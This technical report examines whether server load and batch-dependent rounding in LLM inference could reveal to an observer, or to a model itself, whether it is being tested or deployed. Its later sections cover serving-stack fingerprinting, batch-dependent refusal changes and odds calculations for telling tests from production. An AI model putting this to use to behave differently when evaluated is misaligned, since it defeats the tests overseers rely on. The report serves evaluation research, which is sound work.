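Dᵤ = Σ wₜ,ᵤ² · ‖Eᵤ(zₜ)‖²

The sum covers all tokens *t* for which the router selected that expert. *w* is the expert's weight for the token, *z* is the token's vector, and the final factor is the squared length of the expert's output. Since this output isn't available until the expert runs, a small linear model predicts its size. The server then loads the experts with the highest totals and gives each token the best of them. An expert that matters to one request may stay unloaded because other experts matter more to the rest of the batch.

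Abbasi and colleagues compared BASE with OEA, SERE, *Lynx* (2024) and ExFold. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B with a batch size of 16 and averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. Ordinary routing scored 82.5.

| Method | How it chooses experts for the batch | Score, few experts | Score, more experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERE | Combines each token's top experts and replaces missing ones with similar experts | 37.5 | 70.2 |
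| OEA | Combines each token's top experts and fills free places from that set | 43.0 | 70.2 |
| Lynx | Uses router scores and popularity within the batch | 46.9 | 81.7 |
| ExFold | Sets a fixed budget, using router weights and output sizes measured in advance | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| BASE | Sets a fixed budget, using predicted output sizes | 76.4 | 82.5 |

The more generous BASE setting produced tokens 60% faster than ordinary routing with almost no loss in average score. Individual answers could still differ, however, and the numbers could carry a signal of server load even where quality is unaffected.

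Load can also affect quality in either direction. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the batch size from 8 to 128, SERE and OEA lost more quality as batches got smaller. A fixed budget of experts should have the opposite effect. With a budget of ten, a request alone on the server gets all eight of its usual experts, but 16 requests must share those ten. Abbasi and colleagues did not measure this, because they adjusted BASE's budget at each batch size to match the speed of the other methods.

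They applied all five methods only during decode, so any effect starts with the tokens the model generates. Oncescu and colleagues built OEA into SGLang, and Abbasi and colleagues ran their comparison in vLLM, but these are research implementations. An outside user can't easily tell whether a commercial service does something similar.

Many ways of running a mixture-of-experts model avoid the problem. Ordinary top-*k* routing without capacity limits does, as do shared experts, which process every token. Removing experts permanently, as in SlimWise, changes the model, but the new model still treats a request the same way in any batch. Skipping an expert because it scores low for the current token is also safe. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the models validated in its batch-invariant mode, which implies that these models do not require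 routing that depends on the batch.

### A production fault that depended on batch size

A software fault can make even an ordinary design depend on the batch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes an example in the service behind its Claude models. The fault gave wrong results only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It was one of three overlapping faults that made some answers worse in August and early September.

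The fault was in the last step of generation, where the software picks a token. Claude's servers use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. To find them, the servers must sort probabilities held on many chips. On Google's TPUs, Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make any mistakes only among the least probable tokens.

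In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and they added a workaround. They later found that some operations ran in bfloat16 and others in 32-bit precision, so different steps could give the highest probability to different tokens. In late August 2025 they deployed new code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. They did not know that the workaround had also been hiding a fault in how the compiler, the program that produces instructions for the TPU, handled approximate top-k. Once the workaround was gone, approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results.

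In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" had 0.33. If the software loses "all" and rescales the rest, the probability of "the" rises to 0.59. Such a fault can change the answer even without a near-tie.

Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the fault, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the problem there. The fault was hard to diagnose because it also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to exact top-k, which took little extra time.

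Anthropic's usual checks, which included benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token need not lead to a wrong final answer. Anthropic also said that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes an outside engineer who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. Testing top-k at many batch sizes might have caught a fault that benchmark averages missed. Anthropic's plans included running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

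The postmortem also makes the broader claim that "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The top-k fault doesn't contradict this, since it was unintentional. Anthropic did not name the batch sizes involved, so we can't conclude that busy servers gave worse answers than quiet ones. A policy like this rules out deliberately using fewer experts at peak hours, but the model's output could still depend on batch size without the engineers knowing.

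## How much load changes what a model writes

Even when load changes the logits, it usually doesn't change the text, because the model's choice of token is likely to change only when the top candidates are nearly tied. A long answer contains many near-ties, so its text is more likely to change.

### From a last digit to a different token

Let *g* be the gap between the two highest logits when a request runs alone. If a different batch moves each logit by at most ε, then at worst the highest logit falls by ε and the second-highest rises by ε, so their order can reverse only if *g* is smaller than 2ε.

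Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of a model run in bfloat16 on two different setups. On one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On the other, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities implies a logit gap of 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, moving one of them by a single rounding step would be enough to make the two words equally likely.

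Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often such flips happen. They ran fixed texts through Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared its top choice for the next token at every position. Because the texts were fixed, a flip at one position could not affect later ones. The top choice changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), all of them among the 1,405 where the gap was below 0.05. Nothing changed when they ran the texts alone a second time.

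Load seems to affect which rounding errors occur, but not how large they are. The typical shift in the gap varied by only 3% across batches of 2 to 64 requests. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same order for all three.

The number format has a much bigger effect. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared three formats on an NVIDIA L4 GPU, again with 32,640 positions and batches of 1 and 32:

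| Format | Significant binary digits | Typical shift in the gap | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.084 | 320 times |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.011 | 45 times |
| FP32 (single precision) | 24 | 0.000012 | never |

Each extra binary digit of precision halves the rounding step. FP16 has three more digits than bfloat16, so its steps are eight times smaller, and the typical shift was also eight times smaller. In both 16-bit formats, about half of the shifts were exactly zero because rounding removed the underlying difference. FP32 makes flips very rare, but it needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

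The effect also depended on the length of the text. With texts of 512 tokens in bfloat16, batches of 8, 16 and 32 left every gap unchanged. With 384 tokens, a batch of 32 still changed nothing, but batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54% of positions. A developer who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that load has no effect.

### How one token changes the rest

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, counted flips as models wrote answers, stopping at the first difference in each answer because the model is continuing a different text after that. Across five models and three benchmarks in mathematics and programming, 0.3–1.3% of tokens flipped. In four of the models, the two competing tokens were nearly always the top two candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, the alternative token was among the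 top two in only 70% of cases.

Small rates add up over a long answer. If every token had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, 61% of answers would still be identical after 100 tokens, but only 8% after 500. Real near-ties between candidate tokens are less evenly spread. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with requests arriving at six per second, generating 512 tokens per answer. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched throughout. After a first difference, the two texts usually differed again almost immediately, partly because the method compares tokens position by position. One inserted word puts all the later tokens out of step, even if the content is similar.

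Rounding differences also remain in the key-value cache, but Chu and colleagues found that they did not build up before the first flip. Until then, the cached keys and values differed from those of a batch-invariant run by a small and steady amount. At the flip, the difference in the last layer's keys jumped by a factor of 12 to 60, depending on the model. When they corrected the cache only at the positions where a token had flipped, about one to two corrections per answer restored the reference text. One or two near-ties can therefore cause all the differences between two long answers that look quite different.

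Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the number format instead of the batch. Whether the chosen token flipped at a given step depended mainly on the gap between the top two logits and on how far the numerical error shifted them relative to each other. The amount of error accumulated over 22 layers did not distinguish the steps that flipped from those that didn't.

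Thinking Machines give an example of how many versions this can produce. They asked Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. The smaller group can account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the larger group must have produced at least 72 through later near-ties. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

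### The same 1,319 problems at three loads

The Feynman experiment shows how much the wording can vary, but not whether the variation affects correctness. Xin and colleagues tested the effect on correctness with GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers. They ran all 1,319 test problems through SGLang with its standard settings and greedy decoding at three loads: 8 requests at a time, 64 at a time, and all at once.

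| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 8 at a time | 1,236 (93.71%) | 1,249 (94.69%) |
| Correct, 64 at a time | 1,239 (93.93%) | 1,252 (94.92%) |
| Correct, all at once | 1,240 (94.01%) | 1,248 (94.62%) |
| Problems whose text changed with load | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems whose final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Most changes in wording did not change the answer, and most changes in the answer cancelled out in the score. Qwen's score rose by four problems with load. If each of the 33 changed answers had been equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong, a net change of up to about six (the square root of 33) would be unremarkable. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the text never changed with load.

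Xin and colleagues also built a set of 26 checks that can detect differences too small to change a word. Each check runs a request twice at temperature 0 and compares the log-probabilities of its first 16 output tokens, bit for bit. Fourteen of the checks change the other requests in the batch, four move the request to another row, and six change how much of its prompt is already in the cache. The last two repeat the same batch to test run-to-run determinism. The standard settings of both engines failed many of these checks, though a few did not apply to vLLM:

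| Model | Failed in SGLang | Failed in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9 of 26 | 19 of 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 of 26 | 2 of 23 |

Between 8 and 16 checks failed on eight other combinations of model, engine and hardware. The engines' deterministic modes passed every check on the two models in the table.

Qwen failed fewer of these checks than Llama, but its text changed on more GSM8K problems. The checks cover only 16 tokens, while a worked solution can be hundreds of tokens long, generated across many different batches. A model that looks stable in a short bit-level test may still change its wording later in an answer.

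### Reasoning models and changes of hardware

Reasoning models write longer answers, so a flip can affect more of the text that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 setups, combining two types of GPU (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They used greedy decoding and let the two reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. The results below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the 30 problems of AIME'24, a mathematics competition, except for one row on the 500 problems of MATH500, another benchmark. The spread is the standard deviation across the 12 setups.

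| | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME problems where the texts diverged | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Average position of the first difference | token 46 | token 430 | none |
| Spread in answer length, in tokens | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Spread in AIME accuracy, in percentage points | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Spread in MATH500 accuracy, in percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

The 9-point spread amounts to fewer than three problems, since the test has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the spread was only about 1 point. The spread in length is harder to dismiss, because the same model given the same prompt might stop after a few thousand tokens on one setup and go on far longer on another.

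These figures mix the effects of load and hardware, but Yuan and colleagues also separate them. When they varied only the batch size on the same GPUs, the spread in bfloat16 accuracy was 3.3 to 13.5 points on AIME, depending on the GPUs, and 0.6 to 1.6 points on MATH500. Batch size alone can therefore produce differences as large as those in the table, although each spread comes from only three runs.

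Hardware also matters. The probability of the top token generally varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S cards. It tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two on L40S cards, but not on A100s. A developer who tests on one kind of GPU and serves users on another can get different numbers even at the same load.

Random sampling doesn't remove these effects, but averaging over many samples makes them hard to see. Yuan and colleagues tested the same DeepSeek model in bfloat16 on AIME, using six combinations of batch size and GPU count. The spread in average accuracy across the six setups was 1.7 points with 16 sampled answers per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Sampling alone could produce spreads of up to 2.3 points with 16 answers and 1.1 points with 64, so neither result shows that the setup changed the model's underlying accuracy.

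### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, near-ties between experts might add to the effect of load. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) looked for signs of this by running one prompt with greedy decoding in five settings: alone, with 8, 32 or 128 identical copies in the batch, and among 128 mixed requests.

In the first sweep, Qwen3-8B, a dense model, produced two different texts across the five settings. Only its answer in the batch of 8 differed from the one it gave alone, starting at token 58. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, produced four different texts and first diverged at token 13. Its experts seemed to make it considerably more sensitive to load.

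That result did not replicate. When Verma repeated the sweep five times, Qwen3-8B produced one text and Qwen3-30B-A3B produced two. Another dense model, Qwen3-14B, also produced two. In a later test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model from a different family, produced an average of 3.8 texts. Verma now concludes only that the mixture-of-experts models were at least as sensitive as the dense ones. Even this is tentative, because the sweeps used a single prompt, the models differed in much more than their experts, and Verma did not record which experts the tokens used.

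The counts may have changed because, under continuous batching, requests sent together don't always end up in the same passes. Verma did not trace the cause.

### Whether the changes have a direction

Load could make a model behave well in tests and badly in production only if it pushed many answers the same way. There is little reason to expect ordinary rounding to do this. Whether a changed digit favours "Queens" or "New York City" depends on how particular sums round, not on what the words mean, so the changes should mostly cancel across many prompts.

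The GSM8K results fit this expectation, as does an experiment by Verma on prefix caching, the reuse of stored keys and values, which also depends partly on load. Verma answered five sets of 200 GSM8K questions with caching off and on:

| Model | Text changed (%) | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

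A third to a half of the texts changed, but average accuracy moved by less than 1 point. Verma did not run the same comparison for batch size.

Results on mathematics might not carry over to safety, where a single token near the start of an answer can decide whether a model refuses a harmful request. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes refusals. Across 15 models, changing the batch turned 159 answers from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. But in a separate study of which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 changes went towards the less safe answer.

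Both imbalances are too large to come from fair coin tosses, but they point in opposite directions, and the evidence behind each is weak. The 15-model study relied on automatic scoring. When Kadadekar checked by hand 63 apparent changes from an earlier study, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which put the true rate at about 0.16% of answers. In the study with 31 changes, Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. That study found no overall effect on safety, but it could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

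Some refusals do depend on the batch, however. Kadadekar reran 55 answers that had seemed to change in earlier tests, and 22 changed again under standard vLLM, but none did in its batch-invariant mode. A particular model on a particular server might therefore lean slightly towards refusing or complying as load changes, even if models in general do not. Kadadekar found that the share of safety answers that changed varied by model, from zero to 2.39%.

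Load thus clearly affects individual answers but barely changes average scores. A developer who compares benchmark averages from a quiet server and a busy one will probably see no difference, even if more than half of the texts have changed, though comparing the texts themselves could reveal this immediately. These experiments measure only the accidental effects of load, because the models they tested had no known reason to respond to it. If training taught a model to use the numerical differences, the changes in its answers might no longer cancel out in the average.

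## How load differs between tests and production, and what outputs reveal about it

Whether server load can reveal deployment depends on how much it differs between tests and production. Developers run tests in several ways and production traffic varies throughout the day, so the two ranges of load overlap.

### How developers run tests

The fastest way to run a large benchmark is to send every question at once. The server fills its batch to the limit of its memory and keeps it full until the queue is empty. Towards the end, only the longest answers are still running, so the batch may hold only a few requests. A single test run can therefore cover a server's whole range of load.

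Many providers also offer a batch interface, where a developer submits a large set of requests and collects the answers later, usually at a discount. The provider chooses when and where to run them. The requests might fill a dedicated server or use spare capacity on one that is also serving users.

Some tests involve only a few requests at a time. A model that spends hours on a programming task may occupy a single place in the batch, with pauses while its tools run. A person who probes a model by hand also sends one request at a time. Developers can choose how many requests to run in parallel. Xin and colleagues, for example, ran the same 1,319 math problems at three loads.

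Outside researchers often test models on production servers. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months through OpenAI's public interface. If such requests share batches with those of ordinary users, they run under production load, and rounding differences can't reveal that they are tests.

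### How production load varies

The most detailed public record of production load comes from Chutes, a platform that hosts thousands of mostly open models. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), in *A Year in LLM Serving*, published data on all 6.12 billion text requests that Chutes handled between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings in UTC, and lower overnight and at weekends. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes a similar cycle for hosted open models, with requests lowest around 6 to 8 a.m. and highest at 3 to 4 p.m. A provider with users in many time zones can have a flatter cycle, especially if it sends requests to whichever region has spare capacity.

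A daily cycle in traffic need not produce an equal cycle in batch size, because operators can change the number of servers. If an operator adjusts capacity perfectly, each server's batch size stays the same all day. DeepSeek uses all its nodes (machines with eight GPUs of the same type) to serve its V3 and R1 models by day, and moves some to research and training at night, according to an English version of its own account, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). Over 24 hours in late February 2025, the service used 278 nodes at its peak and 226.75 on average. Nixon and colleagues likewise found that the number of servers running one popular model on Chutes closely followed the number of tokens it processed.

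DeepSeek's figures also show roughly how large a busy production batch can be. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports about 14,800 output tokens per second per node, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) puts the speed of each answer at 20 to 22 tokens per second. A node must therefore be working on about 700 answers at once, or nearly 90 per GPU. The expert layers handle even larger batches. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* explains that DeepSeek increases the batch size by spreading the experts over many GPUs.

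Less popular models can have very small batches. *Prism* (2025) analyses traffic at two commercial providers, Hyperbolic and Novita AI, where many models had more than 40 to 100 idle periods per hour, each longer than 10 seconds. Even 40 such periods add up to nearly 7 idle minutes an hour. A request that arrives during one of these periods may be processed alone.

Load can also change within minutes. On Chutes, requests to most models came in bursts, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods. On one busy day, most servers running the same model handled similar numbers of requests per minute, but a few went quiet around midday. *AGFT* (2025) also describes strong short-term variation in public records from Microsoft's Azure cloud from 2023 and 2024. In those records, the share of requests that consisted mostly of generated text fell from 1.5% to 0.1%.

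Tschisgale and Wulff suspected that such cycles affect the quality of answers. They report that daily and weekly rhythms explain about 20% of the variance in GPT-4o's average scores on the physics problem, and suggest that OpenAI's handling of server load may be the cause. The study is not good evidence that load affects quality, because they did not measure load and the evidence for the rhythms themselves is weak. They checked nearly 90 frequencies, each against a threshold that random data would exceed 5% of the time, so about four should have passed by chance, and six did. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so averages of ten scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 without any rhythm. The published figures imply that the actual averages varied by almost exactly this much.

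### Where the two ranges overlap

Almost every kind of test has a counterpart in production:

| How the test runs | Likely batch | Production traffic with a similar batch |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 1 | A rarely used model between bursts |
| A fixed number in parallel | A few to dozens | A moderately busy server |
| All questions at once | As many as memory allows, then fewer | A popular model at a busy hour |
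| Through the public interface | Shared with users | The same traffic |

The number of requests alone therefore doesn't identify a test, but it can be evidence if a developer always tests in the same way and production servers usually handle a different number of requests. Under the attention rule described earlier, a production server with 90 long requests per GPU uses one split. A test with 64 such requests uses two splits, and a test with 8 uses nine. If the developer sends all the questions at once and at least 66 fit in memory, the test uses one split, like production.

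To make a test round like production, a developer may need to match the mix of request lengths as well as the number of requests, since the split count can depend on both. On Chutes, the average prompt had about 5,800 tokens, far more than many benchmark questions, and the average answer had about 410.

Prefix caching adds another difference. In the last two months of the Chutes data, most requests reused either almost none of their prompt or nearly all of it. Nixon and colleagues attribute this pattern to conversations, in which each new turn repeats everything before it. A test of separate questions has no earlier turns to reuse, so its rounding could differ from that of a long chat at the same load. This difference would give a model little new information, because its prompt already shows whether there was an earlier conversation.

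### Identifying the serving stack from outputs

Several experiments show that an outside observer can use small numerical differences to identify the serving stack (the hardware, inference engine, kernels and settings). The experiments did not identify load, but changes in load produce numerical differences in the same way as changes in the stack, by altering the order in which numbers are added.

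Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, wanted to let customers check whether a provider uses the GPUs it advertises. They asked a model for random words, which makes many tokens almost equally likely, and collected the log-probabilities of the top candidates. They split each of these floating-point numbers into its sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier to recognize the patterns that each combination of hardware and software produces.

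The classifier worked well when the researchers could run the same model themselves on each candidate stack. In simple comparisons, such as two GPU types or two attention kernels, it was right every time. A harder experiment combined three GPU types, two number formats and three attention kernels into 18 stacks. With 256 requests per stack, accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. All the mistakes involved FP16, and none involved the nine stacks using bfloat16, which rounds more coarsely. On cloud servers running SGLang, accuracy across 16 stacks was 99.1%.

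The classifier can't detect every difference in hardware. In tests with image models, it couldn't tell apart two older GPUs of the same generation. The trace a stack leaves in outputs also depends heavily on the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on some language models and tested it on others, it identified which of four number formats was in use only 23–60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

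Zhang and colleagues report their most relevant finding for server load among the limitations. The logits differed so much between batch sizes that telling hardware apart required reference data from the same batch size. Differences this large might also reveal the batch size itself, but they did not train a classifier to infer it.

Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, showed that an observer doesn't need log-probabilities. They used only the text of the answers, from 30 stacks that combined four engines, six attention backends (the software that computes attention) and three types of GPU. Their prompts were of four kinds:

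- yes-or-no questions;
- requests to recall a rare string of characters from a passage;
- requests to find a number in a long text;
- requests to repeat a sentence 100 times.

Each kind tests a different part of the computation. A yes-or-no answer depends almost entirely on prefill, for example, while a long repetition involves many decode steps and reuse of the cache. The yes-or-no questions work because some are near-ties. Qwen2.5-7B gave these probabilities when asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup:

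| Engine | Attention backend | GPU | Yes (%) | No (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.75 | 62.24 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 49.99 | 49.99 |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.22 | 43.78 |

The gap between the two logits changes by 0.75 from the top row to the bottom row, which is enough to change the answer. One such answer is weak evidence about the stack, but a pattern of answers to many questions can be unique to it. At temperature 0, a classifier identified the engine, backend and GPU perfectly for all three models in the study, with as few as 113 prompts. About 10 prompts were enough to identify the engine reliably.

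Random sampling hides part of the pattern, even with 50 answers to each prompt:

| Temperature | Engine identified (%) | Attention backend identified (%) | GPU identified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 80 | 71 | 78 |
| 0.6 | 76 | 58 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 76 | 46 | 58 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 17 | 33 |

Wimbauer and colleagues also tested whether the method works when load changes. They trained the classifiers on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests, then tested them on batches of 256, at temperature 0. Depending on the model, the classifiers identified the engine 90–99% of the time, the attention backend 77–97% and the GPU 68–97%. They can therefore identify the stack at a batch size they weren't trained on, often with little loss of accuracy.

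This result does not show that text reveals server load, because the classifiers never had to identify the batch size and succeeded to the extent that they could ignore it. The evidence for a load signal is that accuracy fell below 100%, which suggests that the larger batch changed some of the answers. An observer could try to infer load from text by fixing the stack, collecting answers at many batch sizes, and choosing the prompts whose answers change. At best, this would reveal a range of loads that share the same kernels, not an exact number of requests.

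Such an observer needs a copy of the stack to collect reference answers. This is feasible for open models on common software, but Wimbauer and colleagues consider it infeasible for private systems at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their experiments, they also gave every prompt a fixed position in a batch of known size, whereas an outsider cannot control what else is in a production batch.

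An outsider who only wants to know whether a server is busy can find out more easily by timing its answers. On Chutes, the delay before the first token rose sharply once a server's load passed a certain level, especially for long prompts. Numerical traces matter more for an observer who has the text but no timings, or for the model itself. The next section covers the model's ability to sense its own load.

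### Tracking log-probabilities over time

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to notice when a provider changes a model or its serving stack. They send a single letter, "x", and request one token of output with the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Because other requests and changes of GPU make these numbers vary, they compare averages over many requests. For two sets of responses, they compute

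S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where *n* is the number of different tokens that appear among the candidates, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token *i* in the two sets. To judge whether S is unusually large, they mix the responses, divide them at random into two new sets, and compute S again many times. If random divisions rarely give such a large value, something has probably changed.

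In laboratory tests, ten responses from each version of a model were enough to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning (further training), even with other users' requests in the batch. Checking a model this way every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

They then monitored 189 models at 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed the cause of any. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also works only where the provider returns log-probabilities, which about 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter did.

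The method is designed to be insensitive to load. In the hourly monitoring, each average covered 24 responses, or one full day, so a regular difference between day and night would mostly cancel out. An observer looking for load effects could group the same responses by hour of day and compare busy hours with quiet ones. A consistent difference would still be ambiguous, because a provider might send some requests to other GPUs, or even to a smaller model, at peak times.

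### How many observations it would take

Suppose an observer has found a near-tie whose result depends on load. The likelihood ratio for each result is its probability in production divided by its probability in a test, and it measures how strongly that result favours production over a test.

Take a prompt that usually gets the answer "Queens" but sometimes flips to "New York City". Let it flip 0.8% of the time under test load, the rate at which these words varied in the Feynman experiment, and 10% of the time under production load, a rate chosen for illustration. The likelihood ratios are

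- flip: 0.10 / 0.008 = 12.5
- no flip: 0.90 / 0.992 = 0.907

A flip is strong evidence for production, and its absence is weak evidence for a test. For independent observations, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. In production, the average logarithm per observation is

0.10 · ln(12.5) + 0.90 · ln(0.907) ≈ 0.165

An observer who starts out thinking that production and a test are equally likely needs, on average, about 18 independent observations in production to reach odds of 20 to 1. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and each observation adds an average of 0.165 to the log odds, so the number needed is 3.0 / 0.165 ≈ 18.

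The average conceals a lot of luck. After 18 observations, the possibilities are:

| Flips | Odds | Chance in production (%) | Chance in a test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 to 1 for a test | 15 | 87 |
| 1 | 2.4 to 1 for production | 30 | 13 |
| 2 | 33 to 1 for production | 28 | 0.9 |
| 3 or more | at least 450 to 1 for production | 27 | 0.04 |

In production, the observer would fail to reach odds of 20 to 1 about 45% of the time. Recognizing a test takes longer, because the evidence is mostly the absence of flips. By the same calculation, an observer in a test would need about 39 observations on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 for a test. If 99 in 100 requests came from real users, the observer would need much more evidence to conclude that a request was a test, because the starting odds would be 99 to 1 for production.

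Real observations are not independent. At temperature 0, repeating the same full batch gives the same bits, so asking the same question 18 times under unchanged conditions provides one observation, not 18. Even if the batch changes, its size may stay within a range that uses the same kernels. Load also persists, as the bursts on Chutes show. If the correlation between successive observations is ρ and fades steadily with distance, *n* observations are worth roughly

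n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 18 observations are worth only 2, and the average odds fall from about 20 to 1 to 1.4 to 1. It would take 162 observations to make up for this. An observer could also space them out over several days, but a model that is answering a single request can't.

The calculation also assumes that the observer knows both flip rates beforehand. Without them, the observer can't tell whether a flip suggests tests or production, because a different near-tie might flip more often under test load. The rates depend on the prompt, the model, the serving stack and how the developer runs tests, which outsiders rarely know.

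Outdated rates can be worse than none. Suppose a software update raises the flip rate in tests from 0.8% to 5%, but the observer still uses the old figure. During a test, the average logarithm is now

0.05 · ln(12.5) + 0.95 · ln(0.907) ≈ 0.034

This is positive, so the evidence seems to favour production more and more as the test goes on. After 100 independent observations, the observer's odds would on average favour the wrong conclusion by 29 to 1. Updates like this are a realistic concern, since Chauvin and colleagues detected an average of 0.86 changes per model per year, with a threshold strict enough to miss small ones.

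Exact log-probabilities could carry far more information than a flip. With a complete catalogue for the stack, an observer might identify the range of loads from a single response. The overlap between test and production loads would still limit what the observer could conclude about deployment. If production servers spent 70% of their time in that range and test servers 20%, identifying the range with certainty would give a likelihood ratio of only 3.5 in favor of production.

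## What a model could sense of the load during its own run

An outside observer can compare many answers with a reference, but a model has only one run and no reference copy of its own activations. If a logit comes out as 1.2003, an observer who knows that the value on an idle server is 1.2000 can tell that something has changed. The model doesn't have the idle value to compare against, and a slightly different prompt might also have produced 1.2003.

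The model has its weights, the prompt, the cached keys and values, and the tokens it has written so far. Load can affect its behaviour only by changing the numbers it computes from these. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and deployment, based on how much information about the setting is present in the internal representations that drive its decisions. If those representations contain almost no information about load, load can't change behaviour much.

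Very little information would be enough to matter, because a single bit can separate two ranges of load. In the online discussion *Side channels input versus output*, one participant guesses that rounding errors could give an AI a few bits about the computer it runs on. But there seems to be no published experiment on whether a language model can sense server load. The arguments on both sides rest on measurements of rounding differences and on studies of related abilities.

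### Why load would be hard to sense

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of the differences inside a model. Khatri ran three models with 4 to 8 billion weights in batches of 4, 8 and 16, and compared their activations for the same text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the activation vector at the end of the prompt by 0.5–1.3% of its length, depending on the model. The change was about eight times smaller in FP16 and almost vanished in FP32, as with the logits earlier.

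A shift of 1% is small compared with the effect of changing the text. In an early layer, activations differed by about 0.3% between runs processing the same token, because of rounding, and by about 100% between runs processing different tokens. A model that doesn't know exactly what its activations should be for the current text would have to pick out the rounding from variation hundreds of times larger. The rounding differences also tended to be largest in the directions in which activations vary most from text to text, so their direction doesn't make them stand out either.

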